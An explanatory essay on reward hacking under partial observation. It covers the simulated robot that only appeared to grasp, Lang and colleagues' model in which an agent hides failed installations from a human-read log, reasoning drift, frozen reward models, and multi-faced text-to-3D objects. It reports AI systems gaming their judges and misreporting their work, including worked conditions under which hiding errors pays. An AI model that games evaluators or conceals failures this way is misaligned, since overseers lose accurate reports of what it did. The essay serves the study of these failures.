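# Optimizing against a judge that sees only part of the output

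## How a judge can see only part of an output

Many AI systems learn from a judge, a person or program that scores their outputs, and the judge rarely sees all of an output. For example, a rater may watch only two seconds of a robot's movement, a scoring network may receive pictures of a 3D object from only a few angles, and a manager may read an agent's closing report but not the work behind it. Training raises the score, but how it affects the parts the judge doesn't see depends on how those parts are connected to the visible ones.

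In an early example, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team trained simulated robots on human choices between pairs of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In a flat picture, a manipulator in front of an object can look just like one around it. The developers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth.

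### The general form

Call the system under training the policy. It produces an output, y, meaning the whole thing, including any work or side effects that nobody looks at. A projection, P_v, turns the output into a view and discards the rest; the label v says which view it is, for instance which camera angle or which excerpt. A judge, J, gives each view a number. If the judge stays the same while training goes on, it is a frozen judge. Training then searches for the policy with the highest

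average of J(P_v(y)) over outputs y and views v.

Training produces outputs, takes views of each, scores every view on its own, averages the scores, and changes the policy to raise that average. The designers care about the true value U(y), which is how good the whole output is by their own standard, but U is not part of the quantity that training maximizes. Two outputs that look the same in every view get the same score, however much their true values differ. Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising the true value.

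For the robot, y is the full motion in three dimensions, v is the camera position, P_v(y) is the clip, and J is the evaluators' preference. U measures whether the hand holds the object.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published match to this set-up. It separates a policy's true return from how good its behaviour looks to a human who observes only part of it. The human's beliefs about the missing part also affect the score. In the main example, an agent installs graphics software and the human reads only the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the human thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent gets the best score by hiding errors. In a small experiment, the agent switched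 from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly at the level of suspicion predicted mathematically. A judge's guesses about what it can't see are therefore part of J, and a policy can score higher when those guesses are generous.

### Three ways of not seeing

An unseen part is a piece of the output that appears in no view. A surveyor who never goes up to the attic writes the same report whether the rafters are sound or rotten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the OpenAI work, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used standard robot tasks that normally penalize large torques (turning forces at the joints). They removed the penalty because a person watching a clip can't directly see torque.

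An unseen relation is a fact about how parts fit together that a judge misses because it scores each part separately. Someone who inspects shoes one at a time will pass a pair made of two left shoes, no matter how many angles they inspect each shoe from. 3D generators fail in this way when they give an animal a face on several sides.

A difference is unregistered when the judge can see it but it doesn't change the score. For example, a spell-checker accepts "form" where the writer meant "from". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes a program-repair system that had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The test checked whether the numbers in the result were in order. The "repaired" routine always returned an empty list. The test could see the whole result, but the routine passed because an empty list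 is never out of order.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes all of these cases to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so different behaviours can score the same, as a valid proof and a fabricated argument may. This is correct, but it obscures the fact that the cases need different fixes. If the judge can't see part of the output, it needs another view. If it can't see how two parts relate, it needs a view that shows both at once. If a difference is visible but the judge misses it, a better judge is needed. The robot hand doesn't fit neatly into one case, because a flat image loses most of the depth, but perspective may have left faint traces of it that the evaluators missed. The white lines would have helped either way.

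### Drift and sacrifice

Suppose someone has ten hours for a job, and the judge sees only half of the job. Let the value of each half be the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. An even split gives a true value of about 4.5 and a score of about 2.2. Moving all ten hours to the visible half raises the score to about 3.2 but lowers the true value to 3.2 as well. Any training that raises the score will push in that direction. This is called sacrifice, where the unseen feature gets worse because making it worse raises the score.

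If the unseen half takes no time to produce, changing it doesn't affect the score, so optimization neither degrades nor preserves it. It may stay roughly as it started, which can be acceptable, or it may shift as a side effect of other changes.

Economists described decades ago how human workers sacrifice unmeasured work for measured work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who might stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the test measures. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise produce more goods of lower quality. The paper's explanation is that tasks compete for the same worker's attention. The problem eases or goes away when an employer can separate the tasks, for example by giving them to different people.

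Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI. They treat evaluation as a projection from many dimensions of quality onto fewer, and give the agent a fixed budget of effort. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score, rather than the true value, drives behaviour. An unscored dimension keeps only a share (1 − λ) of its true weight, while a scored one gets an extra term from the reward. The unscored dimensions therefore receive less effort than the designers would choose. The paper calls this inevitable, but the result depends heavily on the shared budget and doesn't cover qualities that take no effort to preserve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more extreme version, in which attributes left out of the score fall to their minimum if optimization under a shared resource limit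 converges.

The best evidence for drift comes from Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). They trained three small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded only the final answer, so the reasoning before it was neither rewarded nor penalized. To test whether the reasoning still read like ordinary language, they showed growing portions of it to other models, without the question, and had them guess the answer. These readers did worse with text from Llama and Gemma than with text from versions of those models trained to imitate written solutions. For the third model, Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. For both Llama and Gemma, separate runs of the same model also followed each other's reasoning less well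 than the imitation-trained runs did. This suggests that each run had moved in its own direction, as one would expect if training didn't favor any particular kind of text.

It is less clear whether preventing such drift reduces reward. Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift includes changes in the answers as well as the reasoning, and changes in the answers alone are enough to give the result. The theorem therefore doesn't settle how much reward a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable, and they ran no experiment to measure this. If the model does lose reward, then what looks like drift on an easy task may become a sacrifice of readability for reward on a hard one.

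### Why no intention is necessary

Training made the robot's movements more common when people preferred the clips of them, and people can prefer a clip for the wrong reason. The robot therefore didn't need to intend to deceive its evaluators, although OpenAI's post describes it as tricking them. Lang and colleagues likewise define "deceptive inflation" without reference to what a policy wants or believes. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference policy, when the human overestimates its return by more on average and the policy also looks better to the human.

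Lehman and colleagues describe a case involving far simpler systems. The researcher Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to keep them from evolving faster copying. His system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying whenever those inputs appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. Deleting the organisms that failed the test was enough to produce these behaviors, without any awareness of being tested.

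A misleading output alone is therefore poor evidence that a model meant to deceive, although a capable model could still deceive on purpose.

### How training pushes the score up

People are too slow to score every step of a long training run, so developers usually train a reward model, a network that learns to predict a judge's preferences and then supplies the training score. The standard way to use one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collect human feedback on a system's outputs, fit a reward model to that feedback, and optimize the policy against the reward model.

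Christiano and colleagues, who popularized the method, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long. Their reward model gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals are R1 and R2, the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip with probability

exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

If two options have equal totals, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one. If one leads by a point, the predicted chance of choosing it is about 73 percent. Fitting the model means adjusting it until these predictions match people's choices. This saves a lot of human time. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

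A reward model also has the blind spots of the people it learns from. Casper and colleagues point out that if the examples leave out something that matters, what the evaluator sees no longer determines how desirable they are. Collecting more choices of the same kind won't supply the missing information. Replacing the people with an AI judge, or with a program that checks final answers, won't help either if the replacement sees only what they saw.

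Developers then have to raise the score, and some methods optimize it harder than others. The mildest common method is best-of-N selection, in which developers sample N outputs from the policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, but it still favours rare flaws that the judge scores highly. If one output in a thousand contains a trick that outscores every honest output, a single draw has a 0.1 percent chance of containing it. The best of 100 will contain the trick about 10 percent of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 63 percent.

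Gradient optimization changes the policy by calculating how a tiny change in each of the policy's internal numbers would affect the score, then adjusting them all slightly to raise it. This is repeated many thousands of times. When the judge is a network and the view is a computed image, the calculation can run back through both, down to single pixels. When it can't, reinforcement learning tries outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A trick that began as one output in a thousand can become the usual output, and later steps can refine it. Optimization pressure is how hard, and by what method, training pushes the score up.

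### What freezing the judge changes

A reward model that is wrong about one clip in a thousand looks excellent in an ordinary test, because the test draws clips at random. Optimization instead moves the policy towards clips that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. If the reward model is frozen, it makes the same error at the next step and rewards the policy for it again.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this directly. They took reward models from successful runs on nine video games, froze them, and trained new agents from scratch. The frozen models did not do significantly better in any game than reward models that kept learning alongside the agent, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed.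 Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected feedback only at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback was frozen, and concluded that fresh feedback is effective in preventing it in these games. The result is solid, but in most of their experiments the annotator was a program that compared clips by the real game score, so it could recognize a worthless trick as soon as one appeared. Evaluators who have only a picture may not be able to, and updating a judge corrects only the errors that someone can see. The method that produced the deceptive grasp also kept asking people for new comparisons during training, but it was a change to the picture that fixed the problem.

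### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show how often this happens and how severe it is. Proofs establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not how often real systems meet them. In experiments with 3D and video generators, anyone can inspect the whole output afterwards and compare it with the views the judge scored. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network err, show how much a fixed network can miss under a determined search, though ordinary training may apply less pressure. Language-model experiments are closer to commercial practice, and researchers can provide or withhold a source text while keeping everything else the same. Observations of working agents show what happens in use, but many causes are mixed together. Trials of remedies are the best check on the explanation itself, because if a missing view causes a failure,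 supplying that view should reduce it.

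## What can be proved about partial views

Take a grid with two rows and two columns, and a judge that receives only the sum of each row and the sum of each column. These two grids give it the same four numbers:

```
1 0        0 1
0 1        1 0
```

In both grids, every row and every column adds up to 1. If the designers want the first grid and not the second, this judge can't help them tell the two apart. A cleverer judge would do no better, because it would receive the same four sums. Each cell counts towards two of the sums, so no part of the grid is unseen. But the sums don't show how the cells are arranged, which makes this a small example of an unseen relation.

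Subtracting the second grid from the first leaves a pattern of ones and minus ones that adds up to zero along every row and column. *Power sum polynomials in a discrete tomography perspective* (2021) calls such a pattern a ghost, which is the standard name. Adding a ghost to any grid changes the grid but not its row and column sums. Larger grids have many more ghosts. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 cells, but its row and column sums provide only 19 independent numbers (ten rows plus ten columns, minus one because both sets of sums have the same total). That leaves 81 independent ways to change the grid without changing any of the sums.

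Extra views help, up to a point. Sums along the diagonals that run from lower left to upper right come to 1, 0, 1 for the first small grid and 0, 2, 0 for the second, so they tell the two apart. But these two larger grids agree on their rows, their columns and all of those diagonals:

```
0 1 0        0 0 1
0 0 1        1 0 0
1 0 0        0 1 0
```

In general, using the notation of the previous section, any frozen judge gives the same score to an output y and every output y′ for which P_v(y′) = P_v(y) in every view v. Training on that score therefore does not favor the best of these outputs over the worst. This argument does not establish whether any of them are bad. If they all have the same true value, the judge's inability to tell them apart does no harm.

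### What X-rays leave open

Researchers in tomography, the reconstruction of an object's interior from X-rays, have studied this problem most closely. An X-ray from one direction records the total density along each line in that direction, much as a row sum does. In *Practical and mathematical aspects of the problem of reconstructing objects from radiographs*, Smith, Solmon and Wagner (1977) studied how many directions are enough. By their theorem, as stated in *Tomography* (2015), any infinite set of directions determines a density in the plane that is zero outside some bounded region, but no finite set does.

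A ghost is fairly easy to build for any finite list of directions. The construction starts with a smooth bump of density that is zero outside a small disk, and takes its rate of change along the first direction. On any line in that direction the bump starts and ends at zero, so the rises and falls cancel and the X-ray is zero. The next step takes the rate of change of this new pattern along the second direction, and so on down the list. Each step makes one more X-ray zero and keeps the earlier ones zero. After a hundred steps, what remains is a nonzero pattern whose X-rays in all hundred directions are zero. The two-by-two ghost is built the same way, with differences between neighbouring cells in place of rates of change.

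The other half of the theorem is that any particular ghost is invisible from only finitely many directions. If it were invisible from infinitely many, its density would have to be zero everywhere, and it wouldn't be a ghost. A new direction chosen at random will therefore reveal it with probability one, so a judge that receives new random views throughout training is in a much better position than one with a fixed set of cameras. This guarantee assumes exact measurement. A ghost can be so faint from the new direction that a real judge doesn't react to it, and the unseen relation has then become an unregistered difference.

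The negative half also depends on the assumption that the density can take any value at any point. Someone who knows more about the object may need far fewer views. *Sets Uniquely Determined by Projections on Axes I. Continuous Case* shows, for a problem from robot vision, that projections onto a horizontal and a vertical axis determine a disk if the density is known to be either 0 or 1 at every point. The two projections fix the shape's area and its moment of inertia, which measures how far the material lies from the centre. The disk has the smallest moment of inertia of any shape with its area, so no other shape matches both values.

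*On the Reconstruction of Static and Dynamic Discrete Structures* (2018) reports that no finite number of X-rays determines shapes in general, even when the object is known to be solid. It also proves that, for any finite list of directions along a grid, some finite sets of grid points remain ambiguous. But according to the same paper, one X-ray is enough if its direction is tilted so that no line in that direction passes through two grid points, because each point then appears separately. *Binary Tomography Reconstructions With Few Projections* (2017) uses the term "extra information" for this kind of prior knowledge about an object, such as knowing that it is binary or that it fits inside a finite grid.

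Human and AI judges routinely use knowledge beyond what they are shown. A doctor reading a scan knows what bodies look like, and the patient's body, unlike an optimized output, was not shaped to pass the examination. The evaluators of the simulated robot hand relied on similar knowledge, and training produced a case in which it misled them. Knowledge about ordinary outputs narrows the set of possibilities only while the outputs resemble ordinary ones, and optimizing for the score can make them less ordinary.

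### Views scored one at a time

Tomography combines all the X-rays before any conclusion is drawn. The judge in the previous section loses more information because it scores each view separately and then averages the scores. In that section's shoe example, suppose the judge has a perfect view of each shoe, so that the two views together determine the output completely. Let f be the score of the first shoe and g the score of the second. The designers want both proper pairs, left-right and right-left, to score higher than both useless pairs, left-left and right-right.

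The two proper pairs together score f(L) + g(R) + f(R) + g(L). The two useless pairs together score f(L) + g(L) + f(R) + g(R). Both totals add the same four numbers, so the proper pairs can't both beat the useless ones. Separate scores can't express the rule that either order will do as long as the shoes differ, though they would work if the designers required a left shoe first and a right shoe second. More photographs of each shoe only add terms to f and g, so the totals stay equal.

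This is why random views, which expose any ghost in the X-ray problem, are not enough for a judge that sums separate scores. The views together are guaranteed to contain the information, but the sum may be unable to use it.

### When neglect raises the score

Equal scores alone don't explain why training should end up with a bad output. The worker with ten hours for a job had a reason to neglect the unseen half, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put that reason into a general model. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A robot maximizes a score that rises with some of these attributes and leaves out at least one. A function C measures the use of resources, and a state of the world is feasible only if C is at most zero. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

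Their first theorem shows that once optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts toward the score. The score would then rise, so the state couldn't have been final.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The score covers only revenue and engagement. For example, suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can go below zero. Utility is then 16. The score can rise steadily along a path through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. The score is only 10 at that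 point, so optimization continues until the attributes are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The score is then 14.1, but utility is also 14.1, lower than at the start. In the paper's plot, utility likewise rises at first, levels off and then falls. Anyone who checked utility early in such a run would conclude that the score was working.

An attribute at its floor may be harmless if the floor is high, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that such a state may even be optimal. The second theorem identifies when the damage has no limit. In that case, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete score eventually takes utility below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds if and only if, for every utility level, the feasible states better than that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it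 either impossible or undesirable.

An example where the condition fails makes it clearer. Let utility be a + b, let the resource limit be a + b ≤ 10, and let the score be a alone. Optimization keeps raising a and lowering b, but each unit lost from b becomes a unit of a, so utility stays at 10. With diminishing returns, the exchange gets steadily worse, because each further unit of a adds less utility while each unit lost from b removes as much as before or more.

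Both theorems depend on lowering an omitted attribute to free resources that a scored attribute can use. If the omitted attribute uses no resources, lowering it frees nothing and the proofs no longer apply. The theorems also assume that attributes are linked only through the resource limit. This assumption fails when an unseen wall holds up a visible balcony, because removing the wall also lowers the score.

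The paper's two remedies follow from the same mechanism. The first is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult because there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is to keep revising the score. The person includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, lets the robot make limited progress, and then chooses again. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions. Combining the two remedies, with suitably chosen attributes, leads to the best feasible state. The remedies are better suited to a score that is too simple than to a partial view, because in this model the person observes the complete state of the world at every revision. Someone who sees only part of it might not notice that diversity had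 collapsed, and so would have no reason to revise the score.

### A score that covers everything

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that letting the judge see every attribute isn't enough to prevent the kind of damage that missing attributes cause. They take up an objection from a 2026 review by Neth, who argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers too few kinds of flawed score. A score can depend on every attribute and still weigh them wrongly.

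Suppose people value 2a + b and the score is a + 2b, with a and b at least zero and a + b at most 10. People would put everything into a, for a value of 20. Maximizing the score puts everything into b, for a value of 10. Cross and colleagues prove a general result for bounded sets of feasible states. Call the frontier the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For any level of human value, some score that rises with every attribute will drive the world to that level or below if and only if the frontier contains a state that bad. Maximizing a score that rises with every attribute always leads to the frontier, so in the example no such score can produce a value below 10. A score that omits a or b does not guarantee this in general.

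They also consider scores that are exactly right almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a collision. If a score matches the first three values but gives the collision 1.0, fully optimizing it causes the collision. In a continuous version of the model, such a score always exists, however strict the test of agreement, because a narrow enough spike at the worst state will pass the test. This is a mathematical version of the frozen reward model that is wrong about one clip in a thousand.

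These are existence proofs, and Cross and colleagues say that training would not naturally produce their spike. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a real reward model is to contain one, but it does show that high average agreement doesn't guarantee safety under unlimited optimization.

### A human who guesses at the missing part

A row sum involves no guesswork, but a human judge's score does, and Lang and colleagues give the guesses a mathematical form.

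In their model, an output is a sequence of states, s, and its true value is its return, G(s), the sum of the rewards for the states in it. The human receives an observation, O(s), such as a log. A belief matrix, B, represents the human's guesses. It has a row for every possible observation and a column for every possible sequence, and each entry is the probability that the human gives to that sequence after that observation. Multiplying B by G averages the true returns with these probabilities. The observed return of a sequence is therefore

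G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

which is what the human, having seen only the observation, expects the sequence to be worth. When the human compares two logs, the probability of choosing the first follows the same exponential formula as in ordinary RLHF, with these expected returns in place of true ones. A standard reward model has no information about the guessing. Given unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to a constant, and the policy is then trained to make the average of G_obs as high as possible.

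A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when there is no excess. A policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these over all the sequences it produces.

In deceptive inflation, introduced in the previous section, a policy raises the average overestimation error and looks better than a reference policy. Its counterpart is overjustification, in which a policy lowers the average underestimation error, leaving the human better informed, but is truly worse than the reference. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor on a detailed account of last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

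The central result, Theorem 4.5, compares a truly optimal policy with a suboptimal one that has the highest average observed return, which the optimal policy doesn't reach. If each state always produces the same observation, the suboptimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the optimal one.

A short argument shows why. For any policy,

average observed return − average true return = average overestimation − average underestimation.

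Compared with the truly optimal policy, the trained policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return, so the difference between observed and true return is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation. Higher overestimation with a higher observed return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with a lower true return is overjustification.

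### How much suspicion is enough

Under the paper's rewards, the agent in the installation example first earns 1 point by installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also attempt the installation with error messages suppressed, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r points because the human dislikes having information hidden. Let h be the human's suspicion, the probability the human assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows the driver installation but contains nothing about CUDA.

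| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Human's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver installed, CUDA never tried | Driver only | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver only | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

Successes look the same with or without suppression, so the choice matters only after a failure. Hiding it earns an estimate of 1 − h(5 + r), and logging it earns −4. Hiding pays as long as the first number is larger, which means

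h < 5 / (5 + r).

The less the human penalizes hidden errors, the more strongly they must suspect a cover-up to deter one. If the human subtracts 1 extra point for hiding an error, they must be more than 83 percent sure of a cover-up before honest logging becomes the better choice. If they subtract 5, the threshold is 50 percent.

Suppose the installation works half the time, r is 1, and h is one half. Honest logging has an average true return of 3.5, and the human estimates it correctly. Hiding errors has an average true return of 3, but the human estimates it at 4.5 on average, which is 1.5 points too high. Training therefore favors hiding errors, because its apparent return is one point higher than that of honest logging, even though its true return is half a point lower.

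Making evaluators more suspicious can also fail, as the same example shows. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best policy is now to install the driver and stop, for a return of 1. But the log of an agent that stops is identical to the log of one that hid a failure. With h at 0.9 and r still at 1, the evaluator estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors logged has a true return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, and this is the best score available. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This is overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero and below one third, no level of suspicion produces the right policy, because low suspicion rewards hiding failures and high suspicion rewards attempts that are not worth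 making.

A second example reverses the meaning of a silent log. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary setting logs only errors, so a silent log means either that NumPy installed without trouble or that the agent never tried. A verbose setting proves success but produces a long log that the human would rather not read. Suppose that installation works half the time and that the long log lowers the score by 1 point. If the human believes a silent log has more than a 30 percent chance of meaning success, the agent scores highest by stopping after Python and getting credit for a NumPy installation it never attempted. Below 30 percent, it scores highest by using verbose logging. The best policy, installing NumPy with the ordinary setting, never scores highest, because doing nothing produces the same log as a quiet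 success and carries no risk of a visible error.

### Correcting for what the human saw

Standard training goes wrong here partly because it treats guesses as full knowledge. Lang and colleagues ask how much would improve if the training method knew B exactly. It could then look for a return function G that explains the human's choices, given what the human saw and believed.

Several return functions may explain the same choices, and the paper describes exactly which ones. Let Γ be the operation that adds up rewards for single states to give returns for whole sequences. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that can arise in this way. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the return function that averages to zero under the human's beliefs, for every observation. The paper calls the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. Adding any member of it to the true return function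 leaves every choice probability unchanged. Such a change is a ghost in what the learner infers about the human's wishes, whereas the earlier ghosts were in the output.

The CUDA example has such a ghost. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and we can assume the human who sees that log thinks the two cases equally likely. If success with suppression then earns 100 more points and success with ordinary logging earns 100 fewer, the human's estimate for the log is still 11. Every comparison comes out as before, so no number of comparisons can rule out the altered rewards, but an agent trained on them will suppress errors.

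In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, even though a silent log has two explanations. The other sequences, which the human can identify from their logs, determine the value of stopping after Python. Given the human's average for the silent log and the weights in that average, the learner can then solve for the value of a quiet success. Partial observation therefore doesn't always destroy the information needed to recover what the human wants.

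Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four cases in which standard training had failed, with r set to 1 throughout.

| Task and chance of success | Human's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training with the correct B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries, with errors logged | Stops after the driver (best) |
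| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with verbose log | Installs quietly (best) |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases. The remaining ambiguity explains the failure in the first row. The theory predicts ambiguity in the second row as well, and the researchers attribute that success to luck, so the theory explains only the two NumPy successes. The conditions were also favorable, because a simulated human supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences and the learner had the true belief matrix.

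### How much the assumptions matter

Theorem 4.5 depends less on some of its assumptions than it seems to, including perfect optimization. The argument about the two errors doesn't assume that the trained policy is the best possible. It applies to any pair of policies in which one looks better but is truly worse, so a half-trained agent that fits this description must also show inflation or overjustification. Perfect optimization guarantees that training reaches the policy that looks best. Real training may stop earlier, while appearance and value are still rising together, as they did in the first part of the recommendation example.

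The proof assumes deterministic observations to show that standard training learns G_obs. With noisy observations, the human's choice probabilities are averages of a curved function, so a reward model fitted to them may learn something slightly different from G_obs. The identity that links returns to errors still holds for noisy observations, provided G_obs is averaged over the noise. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

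The belief matrix is a much stronger assumption. The failure results require only that it exist, and almost any pattern of guessing will do, but the correction requires someone to know it. Beliefs differ between evaluators, and nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines holds a probability for every sequence of events that might have produced it. The paper suggests instead modelling people's expectations about a few features that matter to them. It also proves that, when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small the errors must be depends on how close the problem is to being ambiguous. The model of how evaluators choose is also idealized. Lang and colleagues consider it optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

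If the human knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about its environment, the average observed return would equal the average true return, even if the human saw nothing. Estimates for individual sequences could still be wrong, but the errors would cancel. The CUDA trick works because the human's suspicion stays at h while the agent's behaviour changes. An evaluator who learned that the agent now hides every failure would raise h, and the trick could stop working. This is a reason to expect a frozen judge to do worse than one that is updated on the policy's behaviour, although the low-success example shows that more suspicion can also cause harm.

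The environments are tiny. The CUDA example has only seven states and six policies worth considering. Hiding an error is a built-in action, so the theory doesn't show how hard it would be for a large model to discover the equivalent. The theory also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so it excludes an agent that tells the human directly what it has done, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the balance is growing.

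## Text-to-3D experiments in which objects grow several faces

A text-to-3D generator turns a written description, such as "a corgi", into a digital object that people can look at from any side. In one family of these generators, the judge is a frozen image model that receives only flat pictures of the object, taken by an imaginary camera. This closely fits the general form, with the object as the output and each picture as a projection. The failures are unusually easy to check because researchers can turn the finished object around and count its faces.

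### How score distillation works

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, called score distillation sampling (SDS), in *DreamFusion*. Captioned pictures are plentiful and 3D models are scarce, so they wanted to make 3D objects with an image model alone. They used Google's Imagen, a diffusion model trained only on flat images, and left it unchanged. A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by removing noise. Developers train it by adding random noise to captioned images and having it predict that noise.

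A second, much smaller network represents the object. Given a point in space, it returns the color and density there, and its parameters, θ, are what the method optimizes. They start at random values, and every step then does the following:

1. Choose a random camera position, c, and a light. The camera can be anywhere around the object, from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead.
2. Render the object from that position as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, x = g(θ, c).
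3. Add random noise, ε, to get z = α_t·x + σ_t·ε. The noise level, t, sets how much of the picture survives.
4. Give z and the text prompt to the frozen image model, which returns its prediction of the noise, ε̂.
5. Subtract the real noise from the predicted noise. The difference is a correction for every pixel.
6. Calculate how each number in θ affects those pixels, and change θ slightly so that the picture moves in the corrected direction.

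In symbols, the gradient is

average over c, t and ε of [ w(t) · (ε̂(z; prompt, t) − ε) · ∂x/∂θ ],

and θ takes a small step against it. The three factors are a weight for the noise level, the error in the predicted noise, and the effect of the object's parameters on the picture. A full derivative would have a fourth factor, for the way the image model's prediction changes with its input. Poole and colleagues left it out because it was expensive to compute and unreliable at low noise levels.

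The error in the prediction is useful because the image model has learned what pictures usually look like. If the dog's ear is a smear, the model treats part of the smear as noise, and removing that part leaves something closer to an ordinary ear. If the picture is already very likely for the prompt, the corrections roughly cancel over many samples of noise. Poole and colleagues therefore call the image model a "frozen critic". It gives a direction for changing the picture instead of a single number, but following that direction raises an implied score, roughly the log probability of the noisy picture. DreamFusion ran the loop 15,000 times for each prompt, which took about an hour and a half.

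Poole and colleagues had to block several ways of producing good pictures without a good object. Material could fill the space right in front of the camera, much as the simulated robot put its manipulator there, so they confined the object to a sphere. Optimization could also produce a flat surface with a squirrel painted on it, which looks the same as a solid squirrel from some angles. To expose the shape, they rendered some pictures in plain white, with only light and shadow. Surfaces could then turn away from the camera to make the shading darker, so they added a penalty to prevent this. Even with these measures, the result was sometimes a flat surface with the whole scene painted on it.

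### Why cameras on every side don't help

The best-known failure is the Janus problem, named after the Roman god with two faces. In *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023) describe it as an object's most typical view appearing in several directions. For example, a person or an animal has another face where the back of the head should be.

DreamFusion's cameras go all the way around the object, so they capture the back of the head, though they barely capture the underside because no camera goes far below the horizontal. But each correction depends on a single picture. If a dog has a second face on the back of its head, a camera behind it gives the image model a plausible picture of a dog, and nothing in that picture shows that there is another face on the other side. Adding cameras would only produce more plausible pictures, because the error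 is in how the views fit together and the image model judges each one separately.

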